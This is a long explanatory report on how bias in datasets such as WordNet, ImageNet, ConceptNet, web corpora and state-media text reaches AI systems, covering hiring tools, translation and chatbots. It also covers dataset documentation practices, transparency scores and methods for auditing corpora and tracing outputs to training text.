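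Hiring software can discriminate for reasons other than biased data. According to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026), software used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected female applicants over 55 and male applicants over 60. In 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which described the case as its first about AI hiring discrimination. The age limits were a setting in the software, not learned from a dataset, so better data would not have helped the applicants.

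### WordNet's insults in image collections

WordNet is a database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a kind of table). It includes slurs, as large dictionaries generally do. These slurs became a problem when researchers used WordNet's nouns as labels for photographs.

Tiny Images was a collection of 79.3 million small pictures that researchers at MIT and New York University gathered automatically from search engines. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found ethnic slurs among its labels. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a single racial slur, and that other labels included "child molester". In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators attributed the labels to automated collection based on nouns from WordNet. They apologised and withdrew the collection.

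The creators estimated that 23% of the images show people, so the collection probably displayed photographs of real people under insulting labels. The effects beyond the collection are less clear. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that the paper describing Tiny Images had more than 1,700 citations and that researchers had used the images to develop numerous algorithms. Those citations do not show that any program repeated a slur, and none of these accounts identifies a product that did. The popular CIFAR-10 dataset reused some of the images with independently produced labels, so it did not inherit WordNet's insults.

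The evidence is more complete for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that also took its categories from WordNet. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford released ImageNet Roulette, a web app that matched users' selfies with ImageNet's pictures of people and displayed a label. BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* lists racial slurs, "first offender" and "rape suspect" among the labels. According to Silicon Republic, the app gave the journalist Julia Carrie Wong two ethnic slurs, and she wrote that it was strange to have software identify her with a "racist and dehumanising slur".

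All five links hold here. The app could choose only from WordNet's labels, so no other source could have supplied the words. However, Crawford and Paglen built the app to expose those labels, and ordinary products were much less likely to display them. Most research on ImageNet uses a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so a model trained on that subset cannot label anyone with a slur.

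ImageNet's own team examined all 2,832 of its categories for people (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Fairer Datasets*). The original builders had removed categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but missed many others. Twelve graduate students judged 1,593 categories (56%) unsafe, including slurs and labels that could offend if misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. These categories contained 600,040 images, about half of those in the people categories. Of the other 1,239 categories, the team found only 158 that described something visible; a photograph can't show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist.

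In *Viral AI selfie app gets thousands of racist images pulled from internet*, Yalcinkaya (2019) reported in October that the 600,000 images had been removed from ImageNet, but in December Yang and colleagues still described the removal as planned. Removing the images did not correct other collections. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories in a collection from the Chinese company Tencent.

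### Stereotypes stored as common sense

ConceptNet is a knowledge base of everyday facts that grew out of a project to collect statements from web users. Each entry links two terms by a relation, and one links "lawyer" to "dishonest". In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues turned more than 100,000 entries about 329 nationalities, religions, genders and professions into sentences. They ran two automatic classifiers on the sentences, one for sentiment and one for regard, meaning how favourably a sentence presents a group. The sentiment classifier marked 4.5% of the sentences as positive or negative, and the regard classifier marked 3.4%. For GenericsKB, a knowledge base of sentences from websites, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%.

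These percentages are rough. When the regard classifier marked a ConceptNet sentence as negative, human judges agreed that it was prejudiced only 34% of the time. The classifier also missed 30% of the sentences that the judges considered prejudiced.

The researchers then tested COMeT, an early GPT model fine-tuned on ConceptNet to write new entries. It produced claims that Mexicans cause poverty and Muslims cause terrorism. About 37% of its statements were positive or negative in sentiment, compared with 4.5% of ConceptNet's. The method may explain some of this increase, because the researchers asked COMeT for ten statements about every group for each of 34 relations, even where ConceptNet had none.

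Mehrabi and colleagues also retrained COMeT without the entries that either classifier had marked:

| Measure | Original COMeT | Retrained COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral according to the sentiment classifier | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral according to the regard classifier | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality score from people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

If the marked entries had caused most of COMeT's bias, removing them should have reduced it much more. The remaining bias could have come from entries the classifiers missed or from the text GPT was trained on before ConceptNet. The researchers also found stereotypes in a story generator, but it combined GPT-2 with two knowledge bases, so its output alone isn't enough to tell which source was responsible. The study demonstrates a risk in research models but does not identify anyone they harmed.

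### Sentiment scores for names

ConceptNet's 2017 tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* helps separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of the system. It builds a sentiment classifier from ready-made GloVe word embeddings, computed from Common Crawl text, and a published lexicon of positive and negative words. The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the words held back for testing. But it gave "Let's go get Italian food" a sentiment score of 2.04 and the same sentence about Mexican food 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

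The developer scored 153 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people, then repeated the test with other embeddings. The F-statistic in the table compares variation between these groups with variation within them, so a lower value means less bias.

| Embeddings | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (Common Crawl) | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
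| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Only the embeddings changed, so they must explain the different results. Numberbatch includes a step that reduces bias, but it also draws on ConceptNet's knowledge, so that step may not be the only cause of the improvement. The test showed no trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and the tutorial concludes that there is none. However, Mehrabi and colleagues' filter made COMeT's statements worse, so whether reducing bias lowers quality depends on the method.

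The tutorial is a demonstration, and no business is known to have lost customers because of it. But the developer had noticed a similar problem when analysing restaurant reviews: Mexican restaurants received lower scores for no good reason. In a later ConceptNet post, *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, the developer reports that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to names such as "DeShawn". Perspective's team blamed this on how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary.

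### Gendered translation

Stereotyped translations have reached the public. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues reported that Google Translate translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "He is a doctor", and the Turkish for "he or she is a nurse" as "She is a nurse".

English normally requires a gendered pronoun here, so the software has to guess. It may have amplified a skew in its data by always picking the most likely word. This explanation fits the evidence, but Google has not published the text used to train Translate, so the link to a particular corpus is an inference. In December 2018 Google announced that Translate would show both feminine and masculine versions of some such sentences, which removes the need to guess in those cases, whatever the training text contains.

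### State-controlled media in web corpora

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tried to trace a bias from web text to commercial chatbots. They started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording.

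About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had mostly spread to other sites.

Companies don't publish the corpora behind their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX. This is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training data, though it doesn't show which source it came from.

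To test the effect of such text, the researchers further pre-trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and random web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democracy.

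The commercial models' behaviour was consistent with this experiment. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose each answer about equally often. Results were similar for other commercial models and for real users' questions, with a language model as the judge. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the national language where there was less press freedom.

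Other explanations remain possible for the commercial models. People who write in Chinese may hold different views from those who write in English, and post-training may work differently in each language. But several models' Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which national loyalty alone would not explain. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone. The evidence is strong for Llama 2, where they changed the text, and reasonably good for the commercial models. They did not measure whether any reader came away with a false belief, so harm to readers is possible but has not been shown.

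When Messing, a co-author, repeated parts of the research, every current model tested was still more pro-government in Chinese than in English on questions about China's leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but they completed more of the general web phrases too, so they may just memorise more text of every kind.

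Training is not the only way that state media can affect an answer, because many chatbots also search the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora. It reports that retrieving articles aimed at foreign audiences made a system's answers differ more between languages. An audit of a chatbot with web search therefore can't assume that a slanted answer came from training. The paper also found that outlets under state editorial control supplied 93% of the state media pages in English crawls in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. (These are shares of state media pages, not of the whole web.)

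Some developers have responded by filtering their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the builders of a multilingual model tried to remove Russian state propaganda from its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so an unfiltered crawl would be one-sided. They cite a Latvian regulator's restrictions on websites linked to Russian state media. Filtering cannot supply the articles that censorship kept people from writing, and blocking known sites would miss most of the relevant text if Russian propaganda spreads the way scripted Chinese propaganda does.

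### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had used ten years of job applications, mostly from men, to train an experimental program to score applicants. As The AI Downside recounts, the program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from at least two women's colleges. Amazon tried to neutralise these signals, then abandoned the project because it could not rule out that the program would find other substitutes for gender.

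The shortage of women in the data may not be enough to explain the result, though people often cite it. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would then be no use in predicting who was hired. If Amazon had instead hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, a program that predicted past hiring would learn to mark the word down. A program that rewarded similarity to past applications could penalise the word in either case. More applications from women could fix the problem with rewarding similarity, but not the bias in past hiring decisions. Without Amazon's data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

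It is also uncertain whether Amazon rejected anyone because of the tool. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The Reuters account is credible evidence that the tool discriminated, but it does not identify any applicant rejected because of it.

### Tests of résumé ranking

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested how language models rank résumés in 2024. According to The AI Downside, they combined 554 real résumés with names typical of different races and genders, then ran over three million comparisons against more than 500 job listings. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in only 11%. Names associated with Black men fared worst, losing in nearly every test.

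The 85% figure is the share of statistical tests, across three models and nine occupations, that found a significant preference for white-associated names. It does not mean that white applicants won 85% of individual comparisons, or show how large the preference was.

Only the names differed, so the experiment is good evidence that they changed the rankings. For the same reason, it can't support The AI Downside's further claim that the bias persists without names. The experiment also did not trace the preference to a corpus, but web text is a plausible source, because Caliskan's earlier work found that embeddings from Common Crawl associated European American names with pleasant words. No real applicant lost a job in the test, and Hofmann and colleagues' court decisions about dialect speakers were also simulated.

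Later tests, such as Gaebler and colleagues' hiring audit and Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, have not consistently found the same bias. Neither exactly replicates Wilson and Caliskan's study, which used embedding models to measure the similarity between a résumé and a job listing. The later studies asked language models to assess candidates. The 85% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to every AI hiring tool, and the later results don't prove that a particular employer's tool is fair.

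### The Workday lawsuit

Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the software discriminated.

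Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings that Workday made on November 10. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The judge will hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

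Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these 15,000 people. If it is right about the scoring, most of the group can't show that the system's output affected them. Workday also says that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also makes a weaker argument when it points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will naturally report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare how often each group of applicants succeeded with the features on and off, taking their qualifications into account.

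Even if the applicants win, the case may reveal little about dataset bias. Workday says two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. Bot Mutiny's account of the filings does not identify a biased dataset behind any of them.

### Clinical language models

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the Pile mentions diseases together with demographic groups. They found substantial mismatches when they compared these associations and models' outputs with the actual prevalence of the diseases in the United States. A model that relied on such associations could suggest a disease too readily in one group and overlook it in another.

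The medical texts may be accurate despite these mismatches. Authors may mention a patient's race because it is unusual for the disease, just as writers specify "male nurse". A corpus of accurate sentences can therefore be a poor guide to prevalence.

*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) trained a language model on hospital notes and used it for more than 50 prediction tasks. The model's performance differed between groups of patients and often favoured the majority. The notes could be responsible, but so could differences in the patients' illnesses or in how completely hospitals had recorded them. The study shows a risk in tests, but it did not follow patients whose treatment depended on a model.

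### Stereotypes in current chatbots

LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports on StereoTales, a study in which the AI security company Giskard tested 23 models in ten languages. All of them, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, reproduced harmful associations. LeMagIT connects the study with a recent controversy over Gemini output that critics considered racist.

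LeMagIT's descriptions of the study and the controversy don't link the stereotypes to particular training data. Web text is a likely source, but post-training can also change how a model portrays people, as it did with the gender of characters in OLMo 3's stories. The similar stereotypes found in 23 models might have a common source, but it could be either shared web text or similar training methods.

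### The cases compared

In this table, "documented" means that a study, a developer or a direct account supports the link, and "inferred" means that the link is plausible but nobody has checked it directly.

| Case | Bias in the resource | System used the resource | Bias in the output | Somebody worse off | Other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm that happened** | | | | | |
| WordNet and ImageNet Roulette | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented: users received slurs | Yes |
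| WordNet and Tiny Images | Documented | Documented | Documented in the labels | Inferred: people in the photographs | Yes, for the labels |
| Google Translate | Inferred | Inferred | Documented | Documented: stereotypes reached users | No |
| **Harm alleged or uncertain** | | | | | |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Inferred | Documented by Reuters | Documented by Reuters | Uncertain | No |
| Workday | Not identified | Not identified | Alleged | Alleged | No |
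| **Risk shown in a test** | | | | | |
| ConceptNet and COMeT | Documented | Documented | Documented | No | No |
| GloVe and sentiment scores | Documented | Documented | Documented | No | Largely |
| State media and commercial chatbots | Documented in open corpora | Inferred from memorised phrases | Documented | Not measured | Partly |
| University of Washington résumé test | Not examined | Not examined | Documented | No | For the effect of names, but not its source |
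| Disease associations in the Pile | Documented | Documented | Documented | No | Partly |
| StereoTales | Not examined | Not examined | Documented | Not measured | No |

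## What dataset documentation records and whether it gets written

Many links in these cases remain inferences because outsiders don't know what data a system learned from, or what those data contain. Dataset documentation could confirm or rule out some of these links. It records, in a structured form, where a dataset came from, whom it represents, how its makers processed it and what it is fit for. Several formats exist, but people often skip the parts that matter most for bias when they fill them in.

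### What each format is for

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a format specifically for language data. Papers at the time usually explained how annotators had labelled a dataset, but seldom described the annotators or the people who had written the text. Surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied. (It always appeared to be English.)

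Developers can use a data statement to check for selection bias by comparing the people behind a dataset with the people who will use the system. Bender and Friedman want a long version to accompany each new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every paper that uses it. Anyone who builds a dataset out of older ones should attach the older statements. If Google had written a statement for C4 and later developers had passed it on, users of UnifiedQA would not have needed a second paper to learn the name of the corpus. The format is still changing, and Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) is the third guide to writing a data statement.

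*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a longer questionnaire for any kind of data. Its sections cover motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet can therefore reveal problems that a data statement may miss, such as a lack of consent or of anyone to correct errors.

Two other formats are meant for quicker reading. The dataset nutrition label imitates the labels on food, so that a developer can check a dataset before training a model on it. A data card summarises a dataset in a fixed template. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) describes the Hugging Face template, which has five sections, including one on social impact, biases and other limitations.

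None of these formats suits a web corpus well, because nobody can ask millions of unknown authors about themselves. When Dodge and colleagues audited C4, they proposed documenting such corpora at three levels: the sources of the text, its contents, and what the filters excluded. The third level is important because someone who reads only the finished corpus cannot tell what the bad-words list removed.

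### A data statement for one hate speech dataset

Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for the Hate Speech Twitter Annotations, a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets. They did this after the dataset's release, using information from one of its creators.

The first field, curation rationale, covers which texts the makers chose and why. This matters most when a dataset is too large to read. The language variety field covers the dialect as well as the language, because software trained on one dialect may fail on another. The speaker field covers the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and social class of the people who spoke or wrote the text, all of which can affect how people use language. The annotator field covers similar details, since people from different backgrounds may label the same tweet differently. The speech situation field includes when and where people produced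 the text, whether they edited it and whom they were addressing. The text characteristics field covers genre and topics.

The table gives the main entries for this dataset. Bender and Friedman mark most of the gaps in the last column themselves.

| Field | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | The makers searched for contentious terms, some suggested by feminist Facebook groups, and added the timelines of some frequent users of those terms | How much hate speech used other words |
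| Language variety | Mainstream Australian and American English are both present | Which other varieties are present |
| Speakers | More than 1,500 accounts, probably belonging mostly to white people and native English speakers | Gender and social class; age and race are estimates |
| Annotators | 1,065 crowd workers, mainly in Europe and the Americas, and 16 experts with experience of activism (13 women and 3 men, aged 20 to 40) | Anything about the crowd workers except their country |
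| Speech situation | Informal tweets from April 2013 to December 2015, about 23% of them reacting to the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules* | Whom the authors meant to address, except by inference |
| Text characteristics | Racist tweets mostly concern Islam; sexist tweets mostly concern the show or come from people who deny being sexist | How well other kinds of abuse are covered |

Documenting what is unknown about a dataset is also useful. A developer who reads that the dialects are unknown has a reason to test for them, and may not think about dialect otherwise.

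### Checking the dataset against a planned use

The statement would show a developer several problems with using the dataset to train a filter for racist comments on an American local news site with many Black readers. Because the racist tweets are mostly about Islam, the filter might miss abuse of Black people. Most of the writers were probably white and the mix of dialects is unknown, so the developer can't assume that the dataset contains much African American English. Only one of the 16 experts was a native English speaker (the most common native language was Danish), and they may not have recognised how speakers of the dialect use certain words among themselves.

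If the developer also wants to filter sexist comments, a classifier could learn to treat the television show's name as a sign of sexism.

These warnings are good reasons to look for another dataset. If there isn't one, the developer could ask the site's own readers to label a sample of its comments, then measure the error rate separately for comments in African American English.

The worry about dialect is realistic, because the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on these experts' labels was more likely to mark black-aligned tweets as sexist. A data statement would have given a developer reason to test for this gap, but the developer could not have used it to predict the gap's size or to tell how much of it was error.

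Bender and Friedman illustrate a mismatch with an invented hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The hospital adopts an American system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and adjusts it to collect local tweets. The system works badly because a third-party component, trained on edited American and British English, discards most of the tweets as "not English". To catch this, the hospital would have needed a data statement for every component, not just for the system's main dataset, and staff who knew how local people write and had time to compare that with the statements.

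### How much documentation people write

Yang and colleagues checked all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had a dataset card with anything in it. Another 27.3% had an empty card. But a few datasets received most of the downloads, and datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95% of all downloads.

Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. People may put more effort into documenting a dataset that is already popular, so this does not establish that good cards attract users.

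Even complete cards may contain little information about bias. In the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The researchers also identified sections by matching their titles, so a card could count as complete even if its information about bias was wrong.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin examined 100 popular datasets, not all of them text, in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first appeared in 2023). They took 25 datasets from each of four download sites. Very few had more than half of the information the researchers looked for. The documentation described tasks people had already used the data for in 95% of cases, recommended uses in 62%, and uses to avoid in only 2%. No dataset had an analysis of how its use might affect the people in it.

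The researchers checked only each dataset's download page, so some of the missing information may have been in a paper. Still, a hurried developer is most likely to look on the download page. Documentation also varied by site. All the datasets on OpenML and the UCI repository had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute differences like this to the fields each site provides. Adding a field for uses to avoid could probably get more dataset makers to list them, though some might fill it with boilerplate.

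Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *AdaQE-CG*, where they used a language model to analyse 6,481 Hugging Face data cards collected in August 2025. Technical details were the most complete, while privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations got much less coverage. Cards also tended to be less complete when crowd workers had labelled the data (correlation −0.38), even though users most need to know about the annotators in those cases. The study covers only datasets with a linked paper, so it can't show whether the overall share of datasets with cards has risen since 2023.

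Zhang and colleagues also built a tool that writes data cards automatically. It extracts information from the dataset's paper and web page, then fills remaining gaps with material from the cards of similar datasets. Language model judges ranked its cards above those written by people, but human judges preferred the human ones. Automation could save a lot of tedious work on technical fields, but borrowing is a bad idea for fields about people, because a similar dataset may have had quite different annotators. In those fields, "not known" would be more useful than a plausible guess. The published example at least marks the borrowed passages.

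Research papers have similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how annotators were recruited, what expertise they had and how much they labelled, but often omitted their training, language proficiency, pay, social background and agreement with one another.

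Reporting has improved over the period, though unevenly. The Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for responsible research partway through, but other things changed too, so it may not have caused the improvement. Individual entries may be wrong because a language model extracted them. Its agreement with a carefully checked sample was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed no better with each other (0.59), which suggests that many papers are unclear about what was done.

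Missing documentation also makes it hard to judge datasets. *TEDI* (2025) uses 143 questions about documentation to assess more than 100 datasets that combine different media, and concludes that many common ones do not meet minimum ethical standards. A dataset can fail such a test because its makers did something wrong or because they didn't record what they did right.

### What leading developers disclose about training data

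Most companies behind well-known commercial models disclose very little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had made public about their main models. Twelve of the 100 indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including its largest sources of each kind. Five concern the data's properties: size, language mix, subject mix, whether an outside party has access, and whether the description is detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce the data.

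| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on IBM; without it, they would be 25% and 8%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned their only point on data properties for disclosing the size of the dataset. So at most two companies, IBM and possibly Writer, could have disclosed the mix of languages, one of the most basic facts in a data statement.

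The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, so they may not hold for current ones. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. Also, only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

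Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. This is plausible, but IBM's perfect score shows that a company can choose to be open. IBM and the next two companies in the table sell mainly to other businesses, which may expect more documentation. The index leaves out nonprofit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI, which published the corpus behind OLMo.

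A company could earn a perfect score without fully documenting its data. The indicators cover how the company filtered its data, but not whose writing the filters removed or the age, dialect or background of the people who wrote the text. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act now require some transparency from developers of general-purpose models.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

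Bender and Friedman showed that it is possible to write a data statement, but acknowledged that its benefits would become clear only in practice. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment on datasheets in Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. The experiment also appeared as a journal paper in 2021.

Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers, some of them students, a set of 171 photographs of faces and asked whether and how they would use it to build face recognition for a chain of jewellery stores. The task deliberately included ethical problems, such as that most of the photographs showed white men and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to having their pictures used. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. All 23 then worked on the task for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud.

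Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). Four of the seven first did so while reading the datasheet. Ten of the 11 opened it, although nobody told them to. One engineer dismissed several sections as irrelevant, then became uneasy on reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset's use might affect the people in the photographs.

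The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The datasheet also described two of the problems outright, so the experiment doesn't show how engineers would respond to a datasheet with the gaps that are common in practice. The engineers worked with photographs rather than text. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was already on many people's minds.

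Asking engineers about problems may work as well as giving them a datasheet. When Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues, every engineer without a datasheet who had not yet mentioned a problem then mentioned one. The only participant who never mentioned one had received a datasheet but hadn't opened it. Boyd suggests that employers could ask such questions from time to time, since engineers might soon answer "no" automatically to a question on a regular form.

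Evidence from real workplaces is also limited. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* notes that there had been little research on whether these formats meet the needs of the people who make and use datasets. Its 14 interviewees, all from one large technology company, answered questions from a datasheet. Interviews like these can help designers improve a format, but they can't show whether documentation makes systems less biased.

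Boyd's experiment could not measure that either, because the engineers planned a system but did not build one. Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it, since a reminder about bias did little to make the programs in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment less biased.

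## How datasets are audited and what audits miss

An audit examines what a dataset contains and leaves out, while documentation records what the dataset's makers knew and chose to write down. Auditors, who often had no part in making the dataset, can find problems its makers never noticed, but they mostly find the kinds they set out to look for.

### Data audits and behavioural audits

A data audit examines the text itself. It can show that a corpus has a lopsided association, or that a filter removed one dialect more often than another, but not how a model trained on that corpus will behave. Anyone who had counted how OLMo 3's example answers mention occupations would have expected more men in its stories, but post-training produced more women.

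In a behavioural audit, auditors give a finished model chosen inputs and compare its answers. This can show that the model treats two groups differently on those inputs, without access to the training data. But it can't identify the cause, and it is weak evidence about untested inputs.

Thaler and colleagues compared the Dolma corpus with OLMo's output. To show that the data caused OLMo's behaviour, they would also have had to retrain the model on altered text, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

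A data audit can also show that a behavioural test is invalid. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training corpus. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched four corpora for the questions from 82 test datasets. They found little or no trace of 67 of the datasets, but one corpus, RedPajama, contained every question in the test set of COPA, a test of causal reasoning.

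### A corpus audit step by step

Elazar and colleagues built two tools for *What's In My Big Data?* and gave them the same name as the paper. One counts things across a whole corpus, and the other searches it for words and phrases. The researchers ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Their work and Dodge and colleagues' earlier audit of C4 illustrate the usual steps of an audit.

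An auditor first decides whether a sample is enough. Dodge and colleagues used 175,000 random addresses to estimate which countries hosted C4's pages, a sample large enough to measure anything common. Samples often miss rare content. If one document in 100,000 contains a particular slur, a random sample of 1,000 documents has only a 1% chance of including one, even though a corpus of C4's size would contain about 3,650 of them.

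When an audit counts a dataset's sources, the result depends on the unit. Google's patent site is C4's largest source by amount of text, but Elazar and colleagues found that the *New York Times* supplied the most pages, though still less than 0.05% of all pages.

The search tool uses an index that lists the documents in which each word appears, like the index of a book. Thaler and colleagues used it to find Dolma documents that mentioned each occupation. Reading through three trillion tokens for each search would have been very slow.

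Auditors can measure associations by calculating pointwise mutual information or by counting positive and negative words near a group's name. Duplicates complicate this because a stereotype on a page with 1,000 copies counts 1,000 times. About half the documents in RedPajama are duplicates. Auditors should keep the copies if they want to know what a model learned from, and remove them if they want to know what people wrote.

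To examine what the filters removed, auditors need a version of the corpus from before filtering, but few corpus builders publish the text they discard. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's bad-words list only because they had rebuilt the corpus without applying the list.

Checking matches by hand shows how accurate an automated search is in each corpus. Elazar and colleagues searched for personal information using patterns for phone numbers and email addresses, then read 100 matches of each kind from each corpus. In C4, 92% of the apparent phone numbers were real, compared with only 7% in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. An auditor who had checked the pattern on C4 alone would have badly overestimated the number of phone numbers in the captions.

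Reading a search's matches shows how many are wrong, but not how many real cases the search missed. To estimate that, an auditor also has to read documents that did not match. If the target is rare, this can mean reading thousands of documents to find a few misses.

### Tracing an output back to training text

A different kind of tool looks for the source of a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, which for one model is 3.2 billion documents.

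The system looks for the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer, choosing those least likely to match by chance because they are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the team sorted the training text in advance, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary.

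In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure". The system found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction may be the source, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output.

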